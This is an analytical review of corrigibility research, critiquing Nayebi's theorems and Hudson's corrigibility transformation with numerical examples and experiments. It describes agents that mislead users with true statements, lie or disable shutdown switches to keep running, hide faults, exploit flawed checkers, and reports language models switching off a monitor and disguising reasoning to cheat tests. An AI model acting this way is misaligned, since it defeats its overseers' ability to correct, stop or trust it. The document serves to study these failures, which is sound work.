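The agent does better by using a misleading truth to get its own plan refused. It waits, says nothing false and has no impact, so it has every property listed in the first four parts of the theorem. But its incentive to cause a button press violates the third requirement of Soares and colleagues, and it sabotages its assigned task. If no true statement would dissuade the user, no message leads to zero impact. In that case the agent paints the fence for a total of 54.9, and the theorem's claim that U₄ = 0 is false.

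The penalty can also apply when the agent only learns something. Suppose it proposes to test a fire alarm, which the user will allow only if the building is empty. The agent thinks this is 50% likely. The test changes none of five listed quantities, but one of them is whether the building is empty. The user's reply reveals whether it is, so the agent's estimate moves from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. That counts as an impact of 0.5/5 = 0.1, although nothing in the building has changed. If a successful test is worth 1, the agent expects −2.1 + 0.5 = −1.6 from an informative answer. It would rather say something true that makes the user refuse whether or not the building is empty, since it would then learn nothing from the refusal.

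A designer could avoid penalizing the agent for learning by also conditioning the baseline belief b₀ on the human's reply. In the fence example, the designer could list only quantities that no ordinary job should alter, such as whether the power supply works and whether people can still reach the switch. Painting then has zero impact, and the penalty falls only on dangerous plans. But this makes the choice of list matter a great deal, even though the proof is supposed to work for any list.

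Another option is to measure impact before the human replies. A message alone then has no impact on things like fences, so the assumption in step 4 is easy to satisfy. But the penalty would no longer restrain a plan that the human approves. Nayebi's answer to misleading truths would also fail, because it relies on penalizing the agent for what happens after approval.

### Net benefit

Proposition 3 adds that an optimal agent's expected task score is at least zero if the human is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average. This benefits the human only if the task score is the human's utility. The proof uses Theorem 1 to establish that the agent waits, and equates waiting with obedience. Obedience and the two assumptions together make the agent shutdown instructable, so the result follows from Carey and Everitt's theorem.

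Suppose a plan is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, and shutdown is worth 0. A vigilant human who knows the plan's value approves it only when it is worth 1, so the expected value is 0.4. A human who knows only the probabilities expects −0.2 from approving, so they refuse and get 0.

This argument requires only one of the five objectives, waiting. A vigilant human takes account of how the agent behaves, including any habit of lying. If the agent knows the plan's value and always says that the plan is good, a vigilant human with no other information learns nothing from the message, refuses and gets 0. A truthful report would have given them 0.4. Truthfulness can increase the benefit and probably makes vigilance easier to achieve, but the benefit has a lower limit of zero even without it.

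The result also requires a working switch. In the workshop version, the switch can be broken, and if it was broken from the start, a human who refuses a plan worth −1 may still get −1. The task score wouldn't reflect this, because its formula uses the human's reply and assigns the value of shutdown to every refusal.

Net benefit also doesn't require the agent to be useful. The user whose agent talked them out of painting the fence ends up with 0, the same as they would have had without the agent.

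## The same weighted objectives over many decisions

Theorem 1 covers an agent that makes one decision, knows its five scores exactly and maximises their weighted sum perfectly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi relaxes these conditions. Theorem 2 allows for errors, and Theorem 3 adds further rounds and lets the agent create other agents. The February 2026 workshop version keeps both theorems and their bounds from the July 2025 version. Nayebi gives no worked examples for them, so the numerical results below are new calculations from his formulas. Unless stated otherwise, they use the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, a smallest impact |c| of 0.1, and task scores between −1 and 1, so that B = 1.

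### Errors in a single decision

Nayebi allows two kinds of error. The model error ε_model is the largest difference, over every possible course of the game, between the true weighted sum and the agent's learned estimate of it. The control error ε_ctrl is the most that any other policy could add to the agent's true expected score. The agent fails if it acts or switches itself off instead of waiting, says something false, or has an impact. Theorem 2 states that

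Pr(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

In the proof of Theorem 1, each margin Δ is the least that the agent gains by correcting one type of fault. The margins are Δ₁ = 1 for waiting, Δ₂ = 21 for truthfulness and Δ₃ = 0.1 for low impact.

If the agent fails to wait with probability P, replacing those moves with waiting raises its expected score by at least PΔ₁. No change of policy can raise it by more than ε_ctrl, so P is at most ε_ctrl/Δ₁. The same argument bounds the other two faults, and adding the three bounds proves the theorem. The term 4ε_model is unnecessary because ε_ctrl already compares policies by their true scores. If ε_ctrl instead measured how far the agent falls short on its learned objective, the proof would need 2ε_model.

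With these weights, C is 1 + 0.05 + 10, or about 11. A failure rate of at most 1% therefore requires a total error below 0.0009, on a scale where waiting instead of acting is worth 68. Most of C comes from the small margin for impact, which the designer can widen. The weights 200, 122, 121, 120 and 1 reduce C to 0.14 and raise the allowed total error about 80-fold, to 0.07. But larger weights also magnify any mistake in the individual scores, so the tolerance for those mistakes improves only about 15-fold. If the only errors are in the scores, and each can be wrong by e, then e must be below about 2 in a million with the first set of weights and about 33 in a million with the second.

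The abstract describes objectives learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a small error in the worst case. Suppose a fact-checker gives the truthfulness score and passes one false sentence in a million. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but its score for that sentence is +1 instead of −1. This changes the weighted sum by 44 and raises the theorem's upper bound on the failure probability far above 1. The worst case is the right one to consider because an agent that maximises the learned score has a reason to find the sentences that the checker gets wrong.

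In July 2025, Nayebi proposed ways to calculate all five scores for current language models with little compute. For example, automated fact-checking would measure truthfulness, and the probability of a stop token would measure deference. In the workshop version, Nayebi drops this list and says the results are not a ready-made solution for such models.

Theorem 2 also has the same problems as Theorem 1. It implies that the probability of failure is zero when there are no errors, but the assistant that is 99% sure a folder is a duplicate maximises its score exactly and still says something false 1% of the time.

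For net benefit, let g be the average task score when the agent commits no fault. Nayebi derives from the human's vigilance that g is at least zero. The expected task score then remains non-negative as long as the total error is at most g/((B + g)C). With g = 0.5, the total error can be as high as 0.03, which corresponds to a failure probability of one third. Requiring net benefit allows much larger errors than requiring a 1% failure rate, because a gain of 0.5 in two thirds of cases makes up for a loss of 1 in the rest.

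### The game with many rounds

In Theorem 3, the game repeats for T rounds. If either party chooses "off", the agent stays off. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its weighted totals, so a total of 56 in the next round counts as 56γ now.

Nayebi calls a policy corrigible in this game if it meets four conditions in every round before shutdown:

1. The agent shuts down when either party chooses "off".
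2. The agent never disables, hides or presses the switch, and its moves never raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing.
3. Every agent that it creates also meets the first three conditions.
4. Within these limits, the agent maximises its task score.

The third condition covers Soares and colleagues' requirement that subagents and successors also obey shutdown commands, which the single-decision case left out. Nayebi satisfies it by definition, because the agent can create a new agent only through a special action that gives the new agent the same five objectives. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent would choose to build corrigible successors, because it can't build any other kind. The definition does settle a question that Soares and colleagues left open, how much effort the agent should spend on making its subsystems obey, because the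 designer has already done that work.

The solution depends on the special action being the only way to create an agent. But the game also allows actions such as writing files. An agent with ordinary access to a computer could write and run a program, and the definition doesn't give that program the five objectives. Penalties for impact might discourage this, but only if the program changes something on the designer's list.

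If the objectives give a patient agent a reason to disable its switch, they give every faithful copy the same reason. The proof also changes one agent's policy and assumes everything else responds as before, so it doesn't cover copies that adapt to one another. Agrawal and colleagues showed that agents that would each defer alone may stop deferring when they act together. A large enough reward for waiting prevents this in a single round, but not necessarily over many rounds. Copies also add to the human's work. Twenty agents that each ask ten questions an hour produce 200 questions an hour, but the theorem's guarantee of net benefit assumes the human stays vigilant.

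### How much the future may count

Correcting a fault now may make later rounds worse. An agent that waits instead of acting gains at least Δ₁ in the current round, but the human may switch it off, and it then loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. Nayebi handles this by assuming the worst. Let B_max be the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The weighted total in any round lies between −B_max and B_max, so a correction can cost at most 2B_max in each later round. The discounted sum of these losses is at most

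2γB_max / (1 − γ),

and Theorem 3 requires each of the three margins to exceed it. The published proof forgets to multiply this loss by the probability of the fault, but this is easy to repair, because the original and corrected policies behave identically unless the fault occurs.

The requirement is very strict. With the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, B_max is 101 and the smallest margin is 0.1, so γ has to be below 0.0005. Better weights help, but only up to a point:

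1. The first four weights are in descending order, so B_max is more than 4α₄.
2. The margin for impact is |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than |c|α₄.
3. The margin can therefore exceed the later loss only if |c|α₄ > 8γα₄/(1− γ), which means that γ < |c|/(8 + |c|).

Since |c| is at most 1, no choice of weights allows a γ of 1/9 or more. The margin for waiting lowers the limit further, because Δ₁ exceeds the later loss only if α₁ exceeds α₃ by more than half the sum of α₄ and that loss. This requirement increases B_max, so the limit becomes |c|/(9 + 2|c|), which is 1/11 when |c| = 1 and 1/92 when |c| = 0.1.

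At γ = 1/11, all future rounds together count for a tenth as much as the present one. At γ = 0.9, which most of the earlier examples used, they count for nine times as much. So Theorem 3 covers only agents that give very little weight to what happens after their current decision.

In his appendix, Nayebi obtains a limit of 1/3 for |c| = 1 by supposing that the designer raises α₄ alone. But the three weights above α₄ have to stay above it, so they must rise too, and they also count towards B_max.

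For higher discount factors, the appendix relies on reward clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. This can't extend the proof to patient agents either. If clipping keeps every round's total between −M and M, the margin between two totals is at most 2M. The possible later loss is 2γM/(1 − γ), so the margin can exceed it only if γ is still below 1/2. The July 2025 version also suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but larger weights increase the possible later loss along with the margins.

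### A patient agent that disables its switch

Patient agents may still behave well even though the proof fails for them. The proof assumes that a correction could cause the agent the largest possible loss in every later round, and perhaps no real situation is that bad. An example of a patient agent that misbehaves would show that the conclusion fails too.

Suppose an agent is certain that the human will switch it off if it waits. It could instead take an action that disables the switch for good. Assume that the payments for waiting and truthfulness stop at shutdown, that the agent could behave perfectly in every later round, and that its task scores are always zero. Let disabling the switch earn the worst possible scores for waiting, switch access and impact:

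| | This round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and the human switches the agent off | 34 + 22 = 56 | 0 |
| Disable the switch without asking | −34 − 23 + 22 − 21 = −56 | 34 + 22 = 56 |

Disabling the switch reduces the agent's reward by 112 in this round. If the game has no end and γ is 0.9, the later rewards are worth 56 × 0.9/0.1 = 504, so the agent disables the switch. From then on, it asks for approval in every round and receives its reward for waiting, although a refusal no longer turns it off. It also gets a full score for switch access in those rounds, because the switch is already disabled and its state doesn't change.

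In general, the agent does better by disabling the switch if 56γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 112, which happens when γ is above 2/3. Three more rounds are enough at γ = 0.9, so the game doesn't need to be endless. The designer can't prevent this by making the reward for waiting very large. When α₁ is much larger than the other weights, the agent gives up about 2α₁ now and gains α₁ in each later round, so the threshold is still about 2/3.

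Lying can carry a smaller penalty than disabling the switch. Suppose one false statement would persuade the human to leave the agent running for good. The agent would lose 44 for the lie and gain 56 in each later round, so it lies if γ is above 0.44. A larger reward for waiting lowers this threshold, because it increases the value of staying on without increasing the penalty for lying. If the agent can avoid shutdown by keeping quiet about a fault, it loses nothing by doing so and stays quiet at any positive γ.

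These examples don't contradict Theorem 3, because its condition on γ excludes the cases where the agent disables the switch or lies. They do show that the theorem's conclusion is false for many of the agents that the condition excludes. The rewards that made the agent defer in a single decision give it a reason to stay on when more decisions follow. Running was worth 1 per step to the agent in the original blocking example and is worth 56 here.

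The result depends on the agent's reward after shutdown. Nayebi specifies a task score for that period but not the scores for the other four objectives. If the designer continues to give the agent 56 per round while it is off, running and being off differ only in the task score, by at most 2 per round. At γ = 0.9 this difference adds up to at most 18 over all later rounds, too little to make disabling the switch or lying worthwhile. This is a simple case of the compensation that utility indifference provides. The amount is easy to calculate here because the designer directly sets the rewards for waiting and truthfulness.

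Another repair is to have the agent consider only the current round's scores on the first four objectives, while still planning ahead for its task. At γ = 0.9, the task is worth between −10 and 10 over an endless game, so the designer can use the gaps from Theorem 1 with B = 10. The weights 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 are large enough. The agent now ignores future rewards for waiting, so they give it no reason to stay on. The proof of Theorem 1 applies in each round, with the same weaknesses as before.

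Neither repair deals with delayed effects. Suppose the human approves a new power schedule that will cut off the switch two rounds later. The agent loses nothing for switch access at first, because the switch still works in the next round. It also loses nothing when the power goes off, because the switch would have failed even if the agent had done nothing in that round. Nayebi measures whether the agent can still be off within k steps, but he sets k to 1, which is too short to detect the problem in time. An agent can therefore wait for approval, say nothing false and have no measured impact while its plan disables the switch. This can happen at any discount factor, including those that Theorem 3 allows.

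### The three bounds

When γ is small enough, Theorem 3 gives limits on the probability of failure, the loss of human control and the harm to the human. The first is

Pr(failure in any round) ≤ C_Δ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

C_Δ is calculated like C in Theorem 2, after subtracting the possible later loss from each margin. The limit is proportional to the size of the errors, so it is zero if there are none, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For γ = 1/12 and ten rounds, the last factor is about 5.6 billion. With |c| = 1, the weights 205, 102, 101, 100 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions at this γ and make C_Δ about 0.39. A failure rate of at most 1% over the ten rounds then requires a total error below 5 trillionths.

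The limit grows exponentially because of how Nayebi measures the control error. He compares policies by their discounted value at the start of the game, where a loss of 100 in the tenth round counts for only about 0.00000002. An agent could be within a millionth of the best possible score and still misbehave in the tenth round every time. If the designer could guarantee that the agent plans almost perfectly from each round onwards, whatever has happened before, the limit would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. This assumption is stronger, but closer to what a designer wants from an agent that runs for months.

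The second bound concerns a "control meter" L between 0 and 1. It starts at 0, when people have full control, and reaches 1 when they have lost it. Each action raises the meter by an amount that the designer assigns to that action's risk, plus some random noise that averages zero. The agent receives no reward or penalty for the meter, which the workshop version describes as a mathematical device for the proof. Nayebi states that if the agent commits no fault, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ is at most

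exp(−λ² / (2T)).

Since L can't exceed 1, this limit is at least exp(−1/(2T)), which is 0.61 for one round, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. Even if the bound is correct, it allows an almost certain loss of control.

Its proof also assumes part of what it should establish. It uses the second condition for corrigibility, that the agent's moves never raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing. But an agent can avoid all three kinds of fault without meeting this condition. Suppose the agent waits, tells the truth and has no measured impact, and the human approves ten actions that each raise the meter by 0.1, taking it from 0 to 1. If the agent does meet the condition, the bound is unnecessary, because a meter that starts at 0, can't fall below 0 and never rises on average has to stay at 0.

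The third bound compares the human's discounted utility with what they would have had if the agent had shut down immediately. Here g is the lowest average task score in any round where the agent commits no fault. With no errors, the human's net benefit is at least

(g − B)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)).

No task score exceeds B, so this guarantee is negative unless g equals B. Nayebi writes that the bound is informative when g is at least B, so the average score in every round must be the highest possible. Even then, the theorem does not allow for any errors. If B is 1, g is 0.5 and γ is 1/12, it guarantees only that the human loses no more than about 0.55, even though the agent brings an average benefit of at least 0.5 in every round.

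The guarantee is this weak because the proof allows immediate shutdown to be worth as much as B per round. If the designer sets the value of immediate shutdown to zero, as Carey and Everitt suggest, the subtraction disappears and the guarantee becomes a gain of about 0.55. But this still requires g to be non-negative, which Nayebi again attributes to vigilance. Over many rounds vigilance isn't enough, because the agent can change what shutdown is worth. Nayebi's assumption that shutdown does no harm covers only the game's starting state. The earlier chatbot that made itself indispensable would satisfy this assumption at first, but later even vigilant users would keep talking to it although it did them more harm than good.

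### Checking an altered agent

So far the designer has chosen the agent's objectives, but an attacker might replace them. Nayebi's Proposition 4 states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this correctly in every case. For any program P, we can build an agent that does nothing but run P until P stops, and then disables its switch. A procedure that could determine whether this agent ever misbehaves could also determine whether P ever stops, so no such procedure exists.

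Some agents can still be proved safe. It is easy to show that an agent whose program does nothing will never disable its switch, and designers can restrict themselves to agents they know how to check. The result also holds only when time is unlimited. In a game with finitely many states and T rounds, like the one in Theorem 3, a computer could in principle check every possible course of events, although the number of possibilities grows exponentially with T.

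If the checker can simulate the environment, trying longer and longer runs will eventually reveal any agent that is able to misbehave, but no finite number of runs proves that an agent never will. When Nayebi extends the impossibility result to overseers who use methods such as debate between AI systems, he reverses this asymmetry by placing the agents that eventually misbehave in the mathematical class that belongs to those that never do. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this classification.

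In his January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi recommends repeated checks over limited periods instead. His Proposition 5 considers whether an agent has exactly zero probability of a violation within H steps, and claims that a fast randomised procedure can decide this. The procedure works as follows:

1. Simulate the agent for H steps, and record 1 if it commits a violation and 0 if it doesn't.
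2. Add random noise to the result, so that it reveals little about any one run.
3. Repeat this many times and take the average.
4. Declare the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

An agent that commits a violation in 1% of runs has an average close to 0.01, so it passes. With enough runs, nearly every agent with a violation rate below 25% also passes. The number of runs in the proof guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true rate, which isn't enough to ensure that a perfectly safe agent passes. More runs would fix this and let the procedure distinguish agents that never commit a violation from those that do so at least half the time. But no fixed number of runs can distinguish a violation probability of zero from every small positive one.

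A stricter rule would reject the agent after a single violation. Without noise, 299 runs are enough to catch an agent with a 1% violation rate 95% of the time, and about three million are enough for a rate of one in a million. But even at the weakest privacy setting that Nayebi allows, the noise in each run is larger than the difference between a violation and none, so distinguishing a 1% rate from zero with 95% reliability takes about 220,000 runs.

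Nayebi also writes that the check can keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, hidden from the checker. His proof is that the checker can run the whole procedure without any messages from the agent's owner. But to do that, the checker needs a copy of the agent, including its weights. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret would have to run the simulations and report the results, and the checker would need some other way to verify those reports.

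## Rewriting a goal so that the agent accepts changes to it

It is dangerous for an attacker to replace an agent's goal, but the agent's designers may need to replace it because they specified the wrong goal, the agent learned a different one, or they changed their minds. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats shutdown as one kind of goal change and gives a method for turning almost any goal, even a bad one, into one that makes an agent accept such changes. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a longer web post by Hudson, gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips but would stop halfway through taking over the world if someone said "please stop".

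### The construction

Hudson's example is an agent that has to reach a target in a small grid. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off the route disables these requests. Hudson only ranks the agent's options, so the values here are illustrative numbers that fit the ranking. Going directly to the target and ignoring any request is worth 10. Detouring to press the button first is worth 9, because the detour takes time. Taking the direct route and obeying any request is worth 5, because half the time the agent is shut down before it arrives.

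An agent with this goal goes straight to the target and ignores requests. If the designer forbids it to ignore them, it takes the detour, because the detour is worth 9 and the direct route is then worth only 5. If the designer instead gives it a reward of 12 for being shut down, an agent that crosses the tile without triggering a request goes back and tries again to trigger one.

The transformation has four steps:

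1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Each action now consists of a base action, such as a move to the left, and a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives during it.
2. Score each base action by its value under the original goal if the agent refused every update, now and later.
3. Pay the agent this score at once, before it carries out the action, and set its discount factor to zero so that it cares about nothing else.
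4. Add a small bonus δ if it chose to accept.

Write Q(s, a, refuse) for the value in step 2, where s is the state and a the base action. The new reward is

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them.

| | Original goal: refuse | Original goal: accept | New goal: refuse | New goal: accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Detour to the button | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 + δ |

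The agent now does best by taking the direct route and accepting. It can refuse without penalty, so using the button would only waste time, and copying the score for refusing into the column for accepting removes the reason to refuse. The agent receives δ for being ready to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it gains nothing by causing one.

Step 2 also has to cover later refusals. Suppose the tile is still two moves away. If the agent assumed a refusal only during the present move when computing the score, it would expect to obey a request at the tile. It would then score the direct route at 5 and the detour at 9, and head for the button.

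Unlike an agent with utility indifference, Hudson's agent has no reason to build an arm that presses the button after a losing coin toss. Its score is calculated as if it refuses the shutdown and accepts the result of the toss, so building the arm would not raise the score.

### The theorem

Hudson places the agent's goal inside the state of the MDP, so that events can change it. Updates count only if they come through channels the designer has designated. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that the agent keeps its goal through such updates, in any selection of states, would not change the set of optimal actions. The original goal in the grid fails this test because, with the guarantee, accepting the update on the direct route would be worth 10 instead of 5 and would also become optimal. The new goal passes because its best option is the same with or without the guarantee.

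Theorem 3.1 makes two claims. The transformed goal is corrigible, provided that the original goal doesn't care which goal the agent holds. If outcomes also depend only on what the agent does and not on the goal it holds, then some optimal policy for the new goal takes the same base actions as the original agent, always accepts, and earns the same expected reward by the original goal until the first request arrives. The proof runs as follows:

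1. The agent gives the future no weight, so its optimal actions are simply those with the highest immediate reward.
2. That reward is the value of refusing plus, perhaps, δ. A refused update changes no goal, so guaranteeing that goals survive updates leaves every reward as it was. The optimal actions therefore stay the same, which is the definition of corrigible.
3. The bonus is the same for every base action. The agent therefore accepts, and picks the base action with the highest value under the original goal, as the original agent would.
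4. Until a request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same consequences. The two agents therefore produce the same events with the same probabilities, and the original goal scores those events equally.

The result carries over to POMDPs if the agent can observe its own goal.

"No cost to performance" covers only the period before the first request. After that the agent obeys, and it usually does worse by the original goal, as the designer intended. The baseline is also an agent that can refuse for free. The new agent does better than one that can't refuse for free, earning 10 while the other makes the detour and earns 9. Training may still be more demanding, as *Defining corrigible and useful goals* acknowledges, because the agent has to learn what each action would be worth after a refusal.

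### What the conditions exclude

The transformation doesn't allow an original goal that rewards the agent for keeping that goal. If the original goal gave the agent 3 points for still having it, an agent with the transformed goal would score 3 more for any action that changed its goal back to the original.

The requirement that outcomes not depend on the goal resembles Holtman's condition that the world not react to the agent's reward function. Hudson expects violations to favour the new goal, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct. Violations could also favour the original goal, for example if a customer won't sign a long contract with an agent that may soon be shut down.

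A third requirement, which appears only in a footnote, is that disrupting the update channel must leave the agent worse off. Suppose the button lies on the direct route, so that pushing it takes no extra time. Pushing it and leaving it alone are both worth 10 + δ, and the agent may do either. If the route over the button is slightly shorter and worth 10.1, the agent pushes it every time. The theorem holds in both cases because the agent doesn't push the button in order to avoid updates, but the human still loses the switch. A designer therefore has to make every way of disrupting the channel lose the agent more value than it gains, including ways nobody has thought of. This falls short of what Soares and colleagues wanted, which was an agent that preserves its programmers' ability to correct it.

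The agent also keeps its old reasons to resist any shutdown that doesn't come through a designated channel. If engineers might cut its power after finding a fault, it has a reason to hide the fault. Hudson's post recommends a network of such channels, for example several buttons, code phrases, time limits and a switch that triggers when someone disrupts the others.

Finally, the construction assumes that refusing an update is always best for the original goal. This fails if, for example, the update comes with faster hardware. In such cases, Hudson suggests using the value of accepting or the value of refusing, whichever is higher. But an agent that scores an action by the benefit of an accepted update has a reason to provoke that update, which violates the third requirement of Soares and colleagues.

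### Interruptions, new agents and self-modification

An update may arrive during an action and interrupt it. Hudson proves that the possibility of such interruptions never changes the agent's optimal actions. This is again because the score is calculated as if the update were refused, so it doesn't matter what an accepted update would have interrupted.

This keeps the agent from rushing to finish before anyone can stop it, but it also makes the agent ignore the consequences of being stopped partway through a task. Suppose one way of repairing a pipe is worth 10 if completed and −100 if someone stops it midway, while another is worth 9.9 and is safe to stop at any point. The agent chooses the first, even if it knows that a request is coming. Holtman's agent had the same flaw. The theorem's performance guarantee doesn't cover the loss of 100 because that loss comes after the request.

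For newly created agents, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create agents without the desired goal. An agent might prefer these actions because an agent that accepts updates may take more resources to build, or because it may be less useful if someone could change its goal. To remove the second reason, Hudson lets the first agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and every agent those create, and then scores its actions as if it had refused. An update to a descendant needs the approval of all its predecessors. A penalty on the listed actions addresses the first reason. If a new agent that can't be updated is worth 12 and one that can is worth 11, any penalty above 1 makes the first agent choose the one that can be updated. It then gets 1 less in value, so the guarantee about performance holds only relative to a goal that already includes the penalty.

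The extension depends on the list being complete, and there is no general definition of what counts as creating an agent. Hudson notes that the more a forbidden helper would be worth, the more the agent will give up to get one on a technicality. Nayebi's game avoided this problem by allowing only one way to create agents. In the post, Hudson also considers leaving the problem to a broader effort to make agents avoid irreversible actions, since other such actions, like starting a nuclear war, are no better than building an agent that can't be corrected.

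Giving the agent its reward before the action takes place is meant to prevent self-modification. An agent that has learned to value the reward signal itself might change its goal to something easy, or persuade itself that all is going well. Here any such change comes too late to affect the reward, and the agent doesn't care about later rewards. Hudson proves that this holds even if training has taught the agent the wrong values for states in which its goal has changed.

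The proof doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its new goal. The score is calculated as if an agent with the new goal would behave from then on exactly like one with the original goal, so switching back appears to make no difference. Suppose a route worth 10.1 passes a terminal that restores the original goal. The agent takes it, and from then on refuses every request. This doesn't count as tampering under Hudson's definition, because the agent chose the route for the extra 0.1. Holtman's simulated agent turned down four cars offered for deleting its balancing term, but this agent would give up its new goal for any gain, however small.

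### How good the predictions must be

In realistic settings nobody can calculate Q, so the agent has to estimate it. Hudson adds a second output to the neural network that chooses the actions. This output predicts the total reward after each action if the agent refuses updates. Hudson regards these predictions as the agent's own beliefs because they draw on the same internal processing as its choice of actions.

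The accuracy of these estimates affects the agent's choice of base action but not its decision to accept. Accepting always earns δ more than refusing because the same estimate appears in both rewards. But if the agent underestimates the direct route at 8.9, it prefers the detour at 9, and a larger δ doesn't help because both routes earn it. When the true values of the routes differ by 1, the agent is sure to choose correctly only if each estimate is within 0.5 of the truth. If they differed by only 0.1, the limit would be 0.05.

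A refusal that sometimes fails has a similar effect. If it fails with probability f, the direct route is worth 10 − 5f, and the agent makes the detour once f exceeds 20%. If the detour reduces the value by only 0.1, that threshold falls to 2%. The post suggests having the agent also assume that its refusal succeeds. Hudson considers this safe because the assumption is almost always true. Hudson also objects that Thornley's proposal makes agents plan around very unlikely ways of surviving a shutdown command.

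An agent that always accepts would never find out what happens after a refusal. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, so the agent can learn about both at once. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* says that when requests do arrive, the agent must actually refuse some of them during training, and conjectures that the share it refuses could shrink towards zero. If the agent refuses 5% of requests at random, it ignores a single urgent request one time in 20, but three in a row only one time in 8,000.

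*MONA* (2025) describes a related method in which the agent also looks only one step ahead, but an overseer estimates how much each action improves future prospects. The agent then has no reason to learn strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Hudson loses this protection by using the agent's own estimates, which he does because human estimates would make the agent less capable. Hudson's agent may carry out a plan that nobody understands, and people can't ask it to stop until they recognise that something is wrong.

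### Experiments in grids and with language models

Hudson's first experiment uses a grid with two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not. Each shuts the agent down with 90% probability, and each has a button that disables it. Reaching the target earns 32. The agent should disable only the undesignated tile, then head for the target and accept any request from the designated one. Hudson trained 64 networks for each of five designs and tested them with both tiles active:

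| Design | Pushed the designated tile's button | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal (δ = 8) | 3% | 89% | 11% |
| Standard training | 11% | 6% | 88% |
| Reward of 2 for accepted shutdown | 11% | 6% | 86% |
| Reward of 128 for accepted shutdown | 11% | 9% | 86% |
| No ability to refuse | 63% | 0% | 48% |

Since requests come only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly all of them. When the designated tile was off, they all reached the target. The last row confirms that agents disable the channel if they lose the ability to refuse requests.

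The row for the reward of 128 is less informative. An optimal agent would choose 128 for shutdown over 32 for the target, so these agents hadn't learned the optimal behaviour. Before the main training, all the networks had practised only routes where they refused. The transformed agents then received their bonus for every action that accepted, while the others received a reward for shutdown only when it happened. The comparison therefore partly measures which reward is easier to learn from.

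In the second experiment, agents collect fruit and earn a reward of 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers, with 90% probability, an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Over 32 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents refused it in about 94%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised pieces, compared with 7.8 for standard agents, and the amount of ripe fruit they collected was also a third lower. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96%), but less well when it was scarce (74%).

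The third experiment involved no training. Hudson gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a program can pass only by cheating. In the first version of the prompt, Hudson told the models to cheat, that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating, and that disguising their reasoning could help. The second version also let them switch the monitor off. The third kept that option but told them to act as though they would use it, "without actually disabling the monitor".

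| | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched the monitor off when they could | 87.5% | 32.8% | 100% |
| Switched it off under the third prompt | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised their reasoning, no option to switch off | 42.3% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Disguised it, with the option | 46.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Disguised it under the third prompt | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The fall in the second row mainly shows that the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to leave the monitor on. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting because the prompt didn't directly forbid it. But the results for Kimi-K2.5 don't fit the theory behind the first step of the construction. A model that can switch the monitor off without penalty should have no reason to hide its reasoning, yet Kimi-K2.5 hid it slightly more often when it had that option. It hid its reasoning less often only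 when the prompt told it to leave the monitor on.

### Whether a trained model would hold the constructed goal

The theorem concerns an agent that already has the transformed goal, but training with the transformed reward may not produce such an agent. In a discussion below the post, Hudson agrees with a commenter that present models probably don't optimise their reward, or anything else. Hudson replies that such models have less reason to resist updates, and that the transformed reward reinforces acceptance with every action, whatever the model's goals are.

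A discount factor of zero during training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changing the training method can reveal incentives that a learner previously behaved as if it lacked. It found high failure rates with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and copies the successful ones. Short-sightedness also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Hudson assumes that the agent considers only what its present action will cause. An agent that instead treats its choice as determining what it does at every step could give up some of its present score to be in better situations at other steps, which would make it far-sighted again. The post lists this assumption among the work's biggest limitations, though Hudson expects ordinary training to favour agents that satisfy it.

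A model might also learn to accept updates only because it thinks the training process rewards this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this kind of motive in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training for capabilities, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

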